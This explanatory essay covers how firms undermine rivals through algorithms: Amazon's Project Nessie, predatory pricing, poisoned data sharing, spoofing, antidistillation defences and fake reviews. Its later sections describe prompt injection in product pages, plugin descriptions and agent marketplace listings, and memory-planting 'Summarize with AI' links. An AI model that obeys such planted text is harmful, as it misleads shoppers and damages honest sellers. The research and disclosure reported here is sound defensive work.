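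This hardly harms the undercutting seller, which follows the price up and is the cheaper of the two when customers return. Neither program punishes the other, so these cycles would not count as collusion under Harrington's definition. They depend on one seller using a rule that always follows competitors' prices, up or down. Musolff found that such cycles were relatively rare, even among products where at least one seller used a repricing tool.

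### Amazon's Project Nessie

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2023) has accused Amazon itself of exploiting competitors' pricing rules on a much larger scale. The FTC alleges that in the early 2010s Amazon tested whether other online stores' algorithms followed its prices and found that in many cases they matched its increases. Amazon then allegedly built a tool, code-named Project Nessie, to predict for each product whether the store with the lowest price would follow an increase. Amazon raised its price on products where this was likely and kept it there after the other store followed.

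Other stores took time to respond, so Amazon was sometimes temporarily more expensive than its competitors. According to the FTC, Amazon considered this worthwhile if others followed its price increases at least 20% of the time. At that rate, four attempts fail for each one that succeeds, so Amazon must have expected a success to earn at least four times what a failure cost.

The FTC says that in April 2018 alone, customers bought more than 8 million items at prices set by Nessie, for almost $194 million. According to the complaint, Amazon calculated that Nessie generated an extra $334 million in profit in 2018 and more than $1 billion from 2016 to 2018, despite lower sales. These figures exclude anything shoppers overpaid at other stores that followed Amazon's price increases. The FTC also alleges that Amazon paused Nessie during Prime Day and the holiday season, when media attention was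 greater, and stopped using it in 2019 but could turn it back on.

Amazon told Fortune (2023) that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" Nessie, an old algorithm. It said it used Nessie on a subset of products for a few years to stop its price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low. This is plausible, since two price-matching programs can drive each other's prices down. But the FTC alleges that Nessie raised prices on products that Amazon was already selling at a profit. Amazon's cost and price records from just before each increase should show which account is closer to the truth.

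No court has yet decided whether the FTC is right about Nessie. In October 2026, Amazon asked the judge to remove the Nessie claims from the case (Riley 2026, *Amazon Seeks To Nix 'Project Nessie' Claims From FTC Suit*). In late November, each side objected to the other's attempts to narrow the trial (Koenig 2026, *FTC Says Amazon Can't Cut Delivery From Antitrust Trial*). The trial is planned to start in late March 2027, and the judge has refused to delay it (Koenig, *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* and *Amazon Can't Push Back FTC Antitrust Trial*).

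### Predatory pricing

A firm can also use low prices to drive out a rival. Such predatory pricing is profitable only if the firm can recover its losses after the rival leaves, which economists call recoupment.

Suppose firms A and B each have a fixed cost of 500 a round, for rent and staff, for as long as they stay in business. At the benchmark, each makes 900 from its sales and has 400 left after fixed costs. Now A raises its output to 90 units, which pushes the price down to the unit cost of 30 even if B sells nothing. Both firms then lose 500 a round, which leaves A 900 worse off than at the benchmark. If B closes, A can produce 45 units at a price of 75 and have 1,525 a round left after fixed costs, 1,125 more than at the benchmark. A price war of ten rounds costs A 9,000, which it recovers in eight rounds of monopoly.

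The classic objection is that A will rarely get those eight rounds. John McGee made this objection in a 1958 study of Standard Oil, the American company whose supposed price wars had become the standard example of predation. B loses 5,000 in a ten-round war but would earn that back in 13 rounds at the benchmark, so it has reason to borrow money and hold out. If B leaves, A's high price gives B or another firm a reason to enter. Ignoring interest, a war of *n* rounds pays only if A then has the market to itself for more than 0.8*n* rounds. McGee also argued that a would-be monopolist would do better to buy its rival. B's business earns only 400 a round and A would gain 1,125 a round from its absence, so both could benefit from a sale at a wide range of prices.

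Economists have since found several situations where predation can make sense. B may be unable to borrow, because a bank can't tell a good firm under attack from a bad firm that deserves to fail. A may operate in 20 markets, so that ruining an entrant in one discourages entrants in the others. In reputation models published in 1982 by Kreps and Wilson and by Milgrom and Roberts, even a small chance that a firm is the kind that always fights can keep entrants away. A low price may also convince B that A has very low costs and will be hard to compete with for years.

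These replies show that predation can be rational, but each requires B or its bank to lack some information. They don't show that predation is common, though they do make it unsafe to dismiss an accusation just because the predator lost money at first.

### Misleading a rival about its own prospects

Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole described a subtler reason to cut prices in *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation* (1986). A new firm often doesn't know how profitable its market will be, so it uses its early results to decide whether to stay. An established firm can spoil those results by cutting its own prices.

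Suppose B has just entered and doesn't know whether demand is strong or weak. The price is 120 minus total output if demand is strong, and 90 minus total output if it is weak. B should leave if demand is weak, because each firm would then make 400 a round at the benchmark, which doesn't cover B's fixed cost of 500. B produces 30 units in a trial round and sees the price, but not A's output.

When demand is weak, A's most profitable output is 15 units, and the price is 45. When demand is strong, its most profitable output is 30 units, and the price is 60. But in a strong market A can secretly produce 45 units, which lowers the price to 45. B then makes 450 before fixed costs, the same as in a weak market, and may conclude that it should leave. A gives up 225 in that round and, if B leaves, gains 1,125 in every later round. This costs A far less than a ten-round price war.

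A clever B would suspect this. In Fudenberg and Tirole's basic model, the entrant understands the established firm's incentive and corrects for it, so it is not fooled on average. The established firm still has to cut its price, because otherwise the entrant would correct for a cut that never happened and think the market is better than it is. Both firms therefore earn low early profits, with little effect on which firms leave, although the prospect of those low profits may discourage firms from entering at all.

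A simple pricing program is easier to fool. If it estimates demand from its own sales and ignores what competitors might be doing, it treats the effects of A's interference as normal market demand. But A has to hide the interference, because on a marketplace with public prices, B's program can detect a price cut and allow for it. A would need private coupons, personal discounts or a burst of advertising that B can't observe.

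### Do algorithms make predation easier?

Two articles by legal scholars argue that they do: Christopher Leslie's *Predatory Pricing Algorithms* (2023) and Thomas Cheng and Julian Nowag's *Algorithmic Predation and Exclusion* (2023). Their strongest argument is that a firm with good data can target discounts only at its rival's customers, whereas a traditional predator has to cut its price for everyone, including customers it would have served anyway.

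In the example of A and B, targeting the discount could make the attack almost free. A sells its usual 30 units at 60 and offers the other 30 at cost to the people who would have bought from B. B sells nothing, while A still makes a profit of 900 from its own customers. But A would have to identify B's customers and keep its own from finding the discount. If B also has pricing software, it can make the same offer to A's customers. If both firms do this, they compete for every buyer and lose their profits, much as in an ordinary price war.

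Algorithms might also make the threat more credible. A human manager may lose patience after six months of losses, but a program can follow an instruction to undercut a particular seller indefinitely. A rival that recognises the rule will expect the undercutting to continue and may leave the market sooner. But the owner can still change the instruction, and is likely to reconsider it as losses grow.

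The argument about recoupment is least convincing for online marketplaces. Software can raise prices as soon as a rival leaves and cut them again when one returns, but a reseller that has dropped a product from Amazon can often relist it within a day, and repricing software will alert it when the price has risen. Predation therefore seems more plausible where entry is slow or expensive, as in airlines or delivery networks, than among resellers of running shoes.

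There is very little evidence on whether learning agents would prey on one another. Leslie relies on legal and economic reasoning rather than experiments with such agents, as do Cheng and Nowag. None of the pricing simulations described so far can show whether agents would do this, because no firm in them can run out of money. One of Calvano and colleagues' tests did have a seller enter and leave the market, but at random, regardless of what its rival charged.

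The exploitation experiments by Rocher and colleagues come closest to driving a rival out. Two of the three victims earned nothing, and a real firm with rent to pay would eventually have closed. But the attacker profited throughout, so it had no losses to recoup. Against Klein's program, the rival's exit could have raised the attacker's profit only from 0.243 to 0.25, so a firm that can exploit a predictable competitor may prefer to keep it in business.

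Trial and error also seems a poor way to learn predation, because a program must go through a long series of losses before it gets any reward. A Q-learning program that picks at random among 15 prices would choose the lowest one ten times in a row about once in 577 billion attempts. It might still learn the strategy in small steps if it could see that its rival was nearly bankrupt, because a single price cut would then bring the reward. A language-model agent doesn't have to discover the strategy by trial and error, since its training text describes predatory pricing.

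A direct test would be fairly easy to build. Each agent in a simulated market would start with limited cash, pay a fixed cost every round, and leave for good when its money ran out. Researchers could compare this market with one in which a new competitor replaces any firm that fails. If agents cut prices below cost only when a failed rival would not be replaced, they would be doing so to get rid of it, because agents that were simply competing hard should behave the same way in both markets.

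## Corrupting the data that competitors learn from

A firm can weaken a competitor by giving its program false data. In the signal-jamming example, A secretly overproduced to make demand look weak to B, but this cost A part of its own profit. False data can mislead B more cheaply, but it can also backfire, because some of B's mistakes would help B.

### Which mistakes help the attacker

Suppose B's program underestimates what buyers will pay by 18 per unit. It predicts that each firm will produce 24 units instead of 30, so B produces 24. A knows the true demand and how much B will produce, and its best reply is 33 units. If B's program overestimates by 18 instead, B produces 36 units and A's best reply is 27.

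| B's estimate of demand | B's quantity | A's quantity | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 too low | 24 | 33 | 63 | 1,089 | 792 |
| Correct | 30 | 30 | 60 | 900 | 900 |
| 18 too high | 36 | 27 | 57 | 729 | 972 |

If A kept producing 30 units, either mistake would cost B 36. The rest of the difference comes from A's response. When B is too pessimistic, it produces less and leaves customers for A to serve, but when B is too optimistic, it produces so much that A has to cut back, much as it would if B's owner had rewarded B for aggression. A would pay up to 189 a round to make B pessimistic. If A were scored on its lead over B (λ = 1), it would pay up to 297 at the same quantities, but it would still lose from making B optimistic.

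An attacker needs a different lie when firms set prices. Suppose A and B make similar products at no cost, and each sells 90 units minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. At the benchmark, both charge 30 and earn 1,800. If B thinks it can sell 18 more units than it really can, it charges 36. A then charges 31.50 and earns 1,984.50, while B earns 1,782. If B's estimate is 18 too low, it charges 24 and both firms earn less than 1,800. Fake orders make demand look stronger, so they would help an attacker in this market but hurt it in the first one.

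Bots may push an airline's fares too high by accident. According to Imperva's *Behind the Booking*, bots that search for flights without buying make demand look higher than it is, which can lead the airline's pricing system to raise fares. Imperva sells protection against bots, so it has an interest in this claim. If the claim is right, other airlines on the same route would gain, even if the bots' owners only wanted to read the fares.

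### Lying to a shared model

Competitors can sometimes learn more by combining their data. In federated learning, each firm keeps its data and sends a central server only a summary or a proposed change to a shared model. Each firm has an incentive to use the others' data and to spoil its own contribution. Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, worked out what happens when firms act on both incentives.

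In their simplest version, every firm wants to estimate the same unknown number, such as how much an average customer spends. Each sends the server the average of its own samples, and the server returns the average of these reports. A firm's reward is

(rivals' average squared error) − λᵢ × (its own squared error).

This λᵢ weights a firm's own result, while the λ in the profit calculations weights the rival's. A high λᵢ therefore means the firm has little interest in harming others. A λᵢ of 2 corresponds roughly to a λ of 1/2.

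A firm can lie by adding random noise to its report. It remembers the noise and removes its effect from the average the server returns, so the lie doesn't make its own estimate less accurate. Its rivals can only protect themselves by relying more on their own samples.

Suppose four firms each have 25 samples, and each sample has a variance of 100. A firm working alone has an expected squared error of 100/25, or 4. If all four pool their data honestly, each has the equivalent of 100 samples, and the error falls to 1. Now suppose one firm adds noise with a variance of 48 to the average it reports. Its report makes up a quarter of the pooled average, so the noise adds 48/16, or 3, to its rivals' error. This brings their error back to 4, while the lying firm's error stays at 1. The firm could do about the same damage without adding noise, by reporting the average of two samples as the average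 of all 25.

A rival that suspects this can average the pooled figure with its own estimate, and equal weights work best against this amount of noise. Its error is then 2.5, which is still lower than if it used its own estimate alone.

This defence is also why the lying has no natural limit. If the rivals always choose the best weights, and the noise in other firms' reports has a total variance of *v*, a firm's error is

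4 − 144/(48 + *v*).

The error keeps rising towards 4 but never reaches it. However much noise a liar has added, its rivals still give the pool some weight, so more noise hurts them a little more without hurting the liar. So no finite amount of lying is an equilibrium, and the pool becomes worthless unless someone changes the rules. Dorner and colleagues prove the equilibrium result for any number of firms, and for firms that shift their reports in a chosen direction as well as adding noise.

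Real firms can't send absurd figures without revealing that they are lying, and the outcome is much better when lies are limited. Suppose no firm dares to add noise with a variance above 4, the natural variance of an honest report. All four add the maximum, and each ends up with an error of 1.6. They would do better if all four told the truth, but pooling still removes most of the error each would have alone.

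Reports can also be informative when the sender wants only to shift the receiver's conclusions in one direction. In *Learning with Conflicts of Interest*, Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues (2026) model a user who reports data to an AI system and wants its model to be set somewhat higher than the data justify. If the correct setting is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the user's reports can carry information only if the user wants to raise the setting by less than 1/4. A user with such a mild bias still wants a low setting when the correct one is very low. A competitor in Dorner's game gains from any error, so it has no such reason to be informative.

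### Making lies expensive

Dorner and colleagues propose fining each firm *C* times the squared distance between its report and the average of all reports, and splitting the money equally among the other firms. The server can calculate the fine without the true answer or any information about who lied.

In the four-firm example, honest rivals that trust the pool suffer *v*/16 in extra error when one firm adds noise with variance *v*. The liar's expected fine rises by 9*Cv*/16. It gets *Cv*/16 of this back, because its noise also moves the average away from the honest reports and so raises their fines. The lie costs *Cv*/2 and gains *v*/16, so honesty is the best policy when *C* is above 1/8. For *N* firms the threshold is

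*C* > 1/((*N* − 1)² − 1).

If *C* is 0.2, the liar would gain 3 and lose 4.8 by adding noise with a variance of 48. When everyone is honest, each firm expects to receive as much as it pays, so any of the four firms whose λᵢ is above 4/9 would rather join than work alone.

The fine fails with two firms. The reports of A and B are always equally far from their midpoint, so the fines they owe each other cancel out and lying again carries no penalty. For the fines to work, the firms would have to pay them to an outsider. The scheme also assumes that money and errors are on the same scale. If a rival's errors are worth millions to a firm, *C* has to be high enough to match.

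A large enough group could use the fine to penalise an honest competitor. Suppose three of the four firms agree to raise their reports by 8. This raises the average by 6, so the honest firm's report looks the most suspicious. At *C* = 0.2, the honest firm pays the others a net 6.4. It also receives a misleading average, which the three conspirators can correct because they know the shift. Dorner and colleagues expect their scheme to withstand small coalitions but acknowledge that a large one could reduce its members' penalties by moving the average.

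Firms that can't pay each other could use a second version, in which the server adds noise to the answers it gives to firms with suspicious reports. Dorner and colleagues have since corrected their theorem about this version. They had overlooked that a firm could escape the punishment by ignoring the server's answer and relying on its own samples. The firm could then send unlimited noise without further penalty. The researchers found the gap while using a language model to try to translate their results into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

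The corrected theorem holds only if firms put no more than a certain weight on their own data, so the scheme works poorly against a firm that hardly needs the pool. Harsher punishment raises this limit, but it also gives honest firms noisier answers, because honest reports differ from one another too. In the four-firm example with λᵢ = 1, setting *C* to 1 keeps firms honest if they put less than about 76% of the weight on their own data. It also raises every honest firm's error from 1 to 2.5, which removes half the benefit of pooling.

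Dorner and colleagues tested the cash version on two more realistic tasks, recognising handwritten characters and judging the sentiment of Twitter posts. In each of 10,650 steps, three randomly chosen writers sent updates to a shared neural network. A third of the writers added noise. The calculated reward was higher when the final network had more error, and any fines were subtracted from it. Without fines, adding noise increased the reward. With a high enough *C*, the amount of noise that maximised the reward was close to zero on both tasks.

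Honest participants paid little in fines in the handwriting test. The heaviest noise reported raised the network's error measure by 0.042, while 90% of honest writers paid less than 0.006 on average, even when the fine was four times a level that already deterred this noise. The results were less reassuring in the Twitter test, where moderate noise raised the error by 0.079 and one honest participant in ten paid 0.034 or more at the highest fine tested.

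A firm can be fined for an honest report that is unusual, as well as for a false one. A firm with unusual customers may therefore stay out because it expects to be fined repeatedly, although its data could be the most useful to the group. The experiments also don't show how firms would behave, because the researchers chose the noise levels and calculated which one paid best. They found that taking the median of the updates instead of the mean was no substitute for a fine. The median reduced the effect of a given amount of noise, but cheats could do as much damage as before by adding more.

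### Sharing less, or refusing to share

An honest firm may still keep its data to itself. *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2023) models firms that use data to lower their unit costs, with each extra record helping less than the last. If two firms share all their data, the one with less always gains. The one with more also lowers its costs, but it strengthens a rival, so it agrees only if the rival brings enough data.

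The table shows the smallest share of the combined data that the smaller firm must hold for the larger one to agree. The values follow from their formulas, assuming each doubling of data halves the part of unit cost that data can remove. Similarity runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones.

| Similarity of the products | Firms choose quantities | Firms choose prices |
|---|---|---|
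| 0.1 | 18% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 35% |
| 0.9 | 40% | 47% |

Sellers of nearly identical goods who compete on price will therefore share all their data only if they hold almost equal amounts. They are more willing to share when the learning task is hard, because extra data then keeps its value for longer. Tsoy and Konstantinov found the same patterns in simulations with several firms, which formed smaller data-sharing groups when products were more similar or the task was easier.

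Firms can sometimes agree to exchange part of their data even when a full exchange would fail. If they can bargain over how much each shares, the firm with less data shares all of it and the firm with more shares only part. When their products are nearly identical and data has only a small effect on costs, a firm with twice as much data as its rival would share about 13% of its data, and a firm with ten times as much would share about 0.1%.

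Full sharing can hurt both firms if they sell the trained model itself and one starts with a better model. *Defection-Free Collaboration between Competitors in a Learning System* (Werner, Karimireddy and Jordan, 2024) describes a market in which every customer prefers the more accurate model, but some will pay more for accuracy than others. If both firms share everything, their models become identical, and they undercut each other until both revenues fall to zero. If only the weaker firm shares, the leader's model improves and both earn more, because a wider gap in quality reduces price competition. The weaker firm doesn't want to catch up fully, because its revenue is highest when its model is 4/7 as good as the leader's.

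Werner and colleagues designed a procedure that gives neither firm a reason to quit. In each round, the leader improves its model using both firms' data. The weaker firm then improves its own model, but stops before the leader's revenue falls below that of the previous round. Unless the weaker firm starts with too good a model, the procedure ends at the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of the two firms' gains.

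Buyers would prefer full sharing, which would give them two excellent models for free. The procedure protects both firms' revenue by holding one product back, so buyers could reasonably object to it even though neither firm harms the other.

It also relies on both firms to exchange information honestly. In this market only the leader has an obvious reason to cheat, because it earns less when its rival improves. The weaker firm earns more when the leader improves, so it would hurt itself by cheating. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (2026) proposes contracts under which the firms gain equally and each does best by truthfully reporting how much data it has. But firms in that model differ only in the quantity of their data, so the contracts do not address a firm that delivers as many records as it promised but makes them worthless.

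### Decoy prices

Many firms use bots to copy prices from competitors' websites, a practice called scraping. A firm that recognises a rival's bot can show it a false price. Suppose firm B's program reads firm A's site and charges one cent less than the price it finds. If A shows the bot $25 while shoppers see $20, B will charge $24.99 and A will make the sale. A false price of $15 would hurt A, because B would then undercut A's real price.

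B can get around the trick by checking A's site through an ordinary browser, and a shopper whom A mistakes for a bot will see the inflated price and leave. A also cannot use the trick on a shared product page like Amazon's.

Researchers have built a platform that imitates airline websites and can change the prices it shows to scraping bots (Chiapponi, Dacier and colleagues, 2021, *Scraping airlines bots*). The team, from the French research institute EURECOM and the travel technology company Amadeus, used it to collect data on how the bots behave. The bots belonged to unauthorised travel agencies and price aggregators, so this was a defence against resellers. It isn't evidence that any airline has tricked a rival into mispricing its seats.

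Decoys can also waste a scraper's resources without misleading it about anything in particular. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) describes AI Labyrinth, a tool from the internet company Cloudflare that sends suspected bots to AI-generated pages meant to use up their time and computing power. This raises the scraper's costs more than it corrupts its prices, although it might do both if the program learned from those pages.

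### False orders that mislead trading programs

The best-documented version of this tactic is spoofing in financial markets. An exchange publishes a limit order book, a list of outstanding offers to buy and sell, and many trading programs use it to predict the next price movement. A spoofer places a large order without intending to trade, to create a false impression of supply or demand.

*Learning Unfair Trading* (2015) describes how spoofing works. A trader who wants to buy first places a large order to sell. Other traders see the apparent supply and expect the price to fall, which pushes it down. The trader then cancels the false order and buys at the lower price. If this moves a $50 share by five cents, someone buying 10,000 shares saves $500. The main danger is that another trader accepts the false offer before the spoofer can cancel it.

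Spoofing still happens even though it is illegal. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier research that found spoofing to be profitable, destabilising and more likely when trading is busy. Another study it cites found that spoofers place their false orders deep in the book, far from the current price, where the orders are less likely to be filled.

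In a simulation in Byrd's *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023), spoofing harmed the high-frequency agents that studied the order book. The simulation had ten of these agents and 1,000 others that traded on their own private estimates of value. Larger false orders hurt the high-frequency agents more, up to a limit, while smaller ones provoked less of a response and earned the spoofer less. An agent that ignored the book would be immune to spoofing, but it would also lose everything it could learn from honest orders.

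A profit-seeking program may discover spoofing on its own. *TradeGauntlet* (2026) notes that Byrd trained a trading agent that did so, and a second program that recognises and discourages spoofing. Spoofers can respond to such detectors by changing their orders, and Wang and Wellman have modelled how manipulation and detection adapt to each other. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, by Wang, Hoang, Vorobeychik and Wellman, analyses spoofing with simulated strategic traders.

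### Spoiling a rival's copy of an AI model

AI developers have a different reason to corrupt what competitors learn. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of a stronger model, the teacher. Companies often distill their own models, but a competitor can also distill them without permission.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and harvested its models' outputs. Both accusations come from the companies that say competitors copied them.

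One proposed defence makes the teacher's answers harmful to learn from. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or part of a word, from a list of likely candidates. In *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), the developer uses a small model as a stand-in for the rival's student and estimates whether training on each candidate token would make the stand-in worse. The teacher then chooses the harmful tokens more often, as long as they are still reasonably likely in a normal answer.

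The defence also gives customers worse answers. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), the student's accuracy drops by about 40% when the developer accepts a loss of about 20% in the teacher's. The student can end up worse than it was before it copied anything. Making the teacher's choices more random barely hurts the student, even when it reduces the teacher's accuracy by the same amount. The defence is therefore much better than random noise at harming the student, but few developers would degrade their main product this much for every customer.

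The method also leaves traces. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) shows altered answers that contain random tokens or repeat one character, which a copier could filter out. It proposes instead corrupting selected sentences in the teacher's reasoning, particularly those where the teacher reconsiders its approach. Corrupting sentences at random had much less effect on the student. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) explores a simpler option, changing the teacher's writing style.

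Results for other kinds of poisoning are weaker. In *DistillGuard* (2026), corrupting 30% of the training answers lowered the student's conversation score from 8.20 to 7.63, but its maths and coding barely suffered. Its coding score was slightly higher than with clean data. A student may also recover later, since developers often continue training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers of its own. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this effect.

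A developer that could identify every copier would normally close their accounts, but a copier that loses an account knows it and can open another. A copier that receives spoiled answers may instead keep paying for them and train on them. Poisoning makes most sense when the developer is fairly sure who is copying and can give everyone else normal answers. All the published tests are researchers' experiments, and none documents a developer spoiling a real competitor's model this way. A competitor could avoid the harm by not copying, which is not an option for a trader who meets a false order or a firm whose partners lie to a shared model.

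## Damaging a rival's standing with platforms and shopping agents

A competitor can also hurt a seller by feeding false data about it to buyers and their software, even if the seller's own programs never see that data.

Suppose a shopper asks an AI assistant to buy a camera on an online marketplace. The platform selects listings from its catalogue and ranks them, using signals such as relevance, customer reviews and how much each seller has paid for prominence. It may also give some listings a badge such as "Best Seller". The assistant then reads the listings near the top. It may ask the sellers' agents about prices or stock, and may draw on what it remembers from earlier conversations. Finally, it recommends a camera or places the order.

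A seller can interfere at every step. Payments and false reviews can change the ranking. The assistant reads the product text directly, so a seller can fill it with claims or instructions meant for the assistant rather than the shopper. An entry planted in the assistant's memory can affect purchases weeks later. The shopper may see only the final recommendation, and a competitor that is no longer recommended may never find out why.

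### False reviews of the hotel next door

Some of the best evidence that sellers attack each other's reputations comes from hotels and predates AI shopping agents. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, studied 2,931 hotels in the 25th to 75th largest American cities. They compared reviews on two websites rather than trying to identify individual fakes, because a good fake looks genuine. Anyone could post a review on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked the hotel through its site in the previous six months, so posting a fake was much cheaper on TripAdvisor.

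Mayzlin and colleagues measured the gap between hotels' reviews on TripAdvisor and Expedia, and compared that gap for hotels with and without a close competitor. Comparing only the sites would prove little, because TripAdvisor's reviewers were harsher in general. One- and two-star reviews made up 25% of the average hotel's reviews there and 15% on Expedia. Comparing only the two groups of hotels wouldn't be enough either, because they may differ in quality. If hotels with neighbours are worse, they should get worse reviews on both sites. If their neighbours post false reviews, the gap between the sites should be wider for them than for isolated hotels.

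The gap was 1.9 percentage points wider for hotels with another hotel within half a kilometre than for isolated hotels. This difference rose to 4.7 points, or about six extra negative reviews out of 120, when the neighbour was an independent hotel with a small owner, but was less than half a point when it was a chain hotel whose owner had several properties.

Mayzlin and colleagues attribute this to the harm an owner faces if caught. A false review helps one hotel, but a scandal can damage every hotel the owner has. After an executive at one Irish hotel was found to have solicited positive reviews, TripAdvisor put a warning on that hotel and removed reviews from others in the same group. By the same reasoning, a marketplace seller with disposable accounts has little to lose if caught.

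The method assumes that the two sites' users don't differ in how they feel about hotels with particular neighbours. This is plausible, since few guests know who owns the hotel next door. The comparison can show how the number of false reviews differs between hotels, but not the total. Independent hotels with small owners also seemed to post about seven more false five-star reviews of themselves than chain hotels with large owners. That result is less certain, because TripAdvisor's users may like independent hotels more than the other site's users do.

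Damaging a rival's standing is profitable only if the buyers it scares away buy from the attacker instead. Mayzlin and colleagues note that this may not happen with two books on the same subject, because each can help the other's sales.

### Text written for a language model

A seller may be able to influence a language model through the text of a web page, without fake customers. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) created web pages for fictional cameras, books and newspapers, then asked commercial AI search engines, including Microsoft's Bing Copilot and Perplexity, to choose among them. Some pages contained instructions for the model that a human visitor would not notice. This technique, called prompt injection, works because language models have trouble telling instructions apart from the material they are reading.

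When the fictional cameras competed with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, hidden text raised a fictional camera's recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%. The rate for the real cameras was 57.9%.

Promotion can also harm a rival directly. In a test with two fictional cameras, Bing recommended both every time when neither page contained hidden text. When camera A's page contained hidden instructions to recommend A, it appeared more than twice as often as B. A was already recommended every time without the instructions, so their only effect was to lower B's rate to below 50%.

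Other attacks targeted competitors openly. In one test, a model chose among plugins (add-on tools) that fetched news from different sources. Praising a plugin as the best source made little difference. A description that falsely accused the developers of all the other plugins of serious crimes worked much better, and such attacks sometimes raised a plugin's selection rate from 0% to over 90%. Nestaas and colleagues conclude that exaggerated claims can work without an explicit instruction. But the description they print also includes an instruction to use only the attacker's plugin, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the accusations.

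The attacker can also put the text on an unrelated page. In one experiment, such a page contained an instruction for Bing to report only stories from one fictional newspaper. This worked in at most 25% of trials, compared with 95–100% for text on a product's own page. But in 80% of the successes, Bing's answer didn't mention the page responsible, so an attacker could plausibly deny involvement.

Nestaas and colleagues also attacked their own lab's website. They added a footnote to the lab's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, claiming that the official website was an impostor. When they asked about the lab through Perplexity, GPT-4o left the official site out of all eight answers. Claude 3 Opus cited it in five of seven, but four of those answers included a warning not to trust it.

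The success rates are now out of date. Nestaas and colleagues reported in 2025 that Microsoft had added more protections after they disclosed the attacks.

### When every seller manipulates

If manipulation works for one seller, its competitors will want to try it too. Suppose 100 shoppers a day ask an assistant to choose between sellers A and B. The table gives invented sales figures, with A's listed first.

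| | B is honest | B manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| A is honest | 50 / 50 | 20 / 70 |
| A manipulates | 70 / 20 | 35 / 35 |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. Each sells more by manipulating, whatever the other does, but if both manipulate, each sells 35 instead of 50 because some shoppers get no useful recommendation and leave.

Nestaas and colleagues found a similar pattern when they increased the number of manipulated pages among four competing products. Honest sellers could raise their recommendation rates by manipulating their own pages too, but all the products were recommended less often than when nobody manipulated. Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything after reading several manipulated pages.

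The dilemma depends on how the model reacts to manipulation. In the plugin test, Claude 3 Opus normally preferred a neutral plugin that drew on several news sources. One manipulative rival could displace it, but when several tried, Claude went back to the neutral plugin or chose none. With a model like this, a seller can gain by staying honest while its rivals manipulate.

Sellers that meet repeatedly could also sustain a truce the way they can sustain a cartel, by threatening to end it permanently after any violation. In the example, a seller that breaks the truce gains 20 sales that day and loses 15 on every later day, so the truce holds if the discount factor δ is at least 0.57. Unlike a cartel, a truce would benefit buyers, because the assistant's recommendations would stay accurate.

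*Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) models manipulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma and finds that capping the success rate of attacks does little to reduce the incentive. The example suggests one reason. Suppose a filter blocks each seller's manipulation half the time. The gain from breaking the truce falls by half, from 20 sales to 10, but the later daily loss falls by more than half, from 15 to 6.25, because manipulation by every seller now does less damage. The threshold rises to 0.62, so the filter makes the truce slightly harder to sustain. Manipulation also remains the better choice on any single day unless it is expensive.

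### A simulated market of shopping agents

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market in which agents represent both customers and businesses. A customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with their agents, receives offers and pays. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating, and an order missing even one of these was worth nothing.

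GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers when the search gave them the three best matches. Agents made worse choices when the lists were longer. In the larger restaurant market, increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

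All the models also tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a better offer. A seller could exploit this without lying to anyone by delaying a competitor's replies. The competitor would then lose sales even if its food was better and cheaper.

Bansal and colleagues also designed five kinds of manipulative restaurant listing. These are more usefully classified by whether they make claims about a competitor than by the earlier test for sabotage, which asks whether an action would be profitable if the rival did not respond. That test is little help here because a restaurant can gain customers from a false rumour about a competitor even if the competitor changes nothing.

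| Tactic | Content of the listing | Whom it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| False authority | Awards and certificates | The restaurant itself |
| False popularity | Invented reviews and customer numbers | The restaurant itself |
| Fear | Reports of contamination nearby | Unnamed competitors |
| Basic prompt injection | An instruction to choose this restaurant | The restaurant itself |
| Strong prompt injection | A false alert that a competitor has closed after a disease outbreak | A named competitor, with accusations against the others |

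The strongest listing attacks competitors and poses as an emergency alert, while the basic injection does neither. Comparing their success rates therefore can't show whether attacking a rival works better than promoting oneself. A cleaner test would compare attacks and self-promotion written with equal urgency.

### Planting recommendations in an assistant's memory

Microsoft (2026) found real companies trying to influence what AI assistants remember. Some websites offer a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. On the sites Microsoft identified, the request also included an instruction to remember the company, for example as a trusted source. An assistant that saves this instruction may treat it as the user's own preference in later conversations.

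Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers checked links in email traffic and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were legitimate businesses in fields such as finance, health and legal services. Anyone can copy the technique using freely available tools, whose makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

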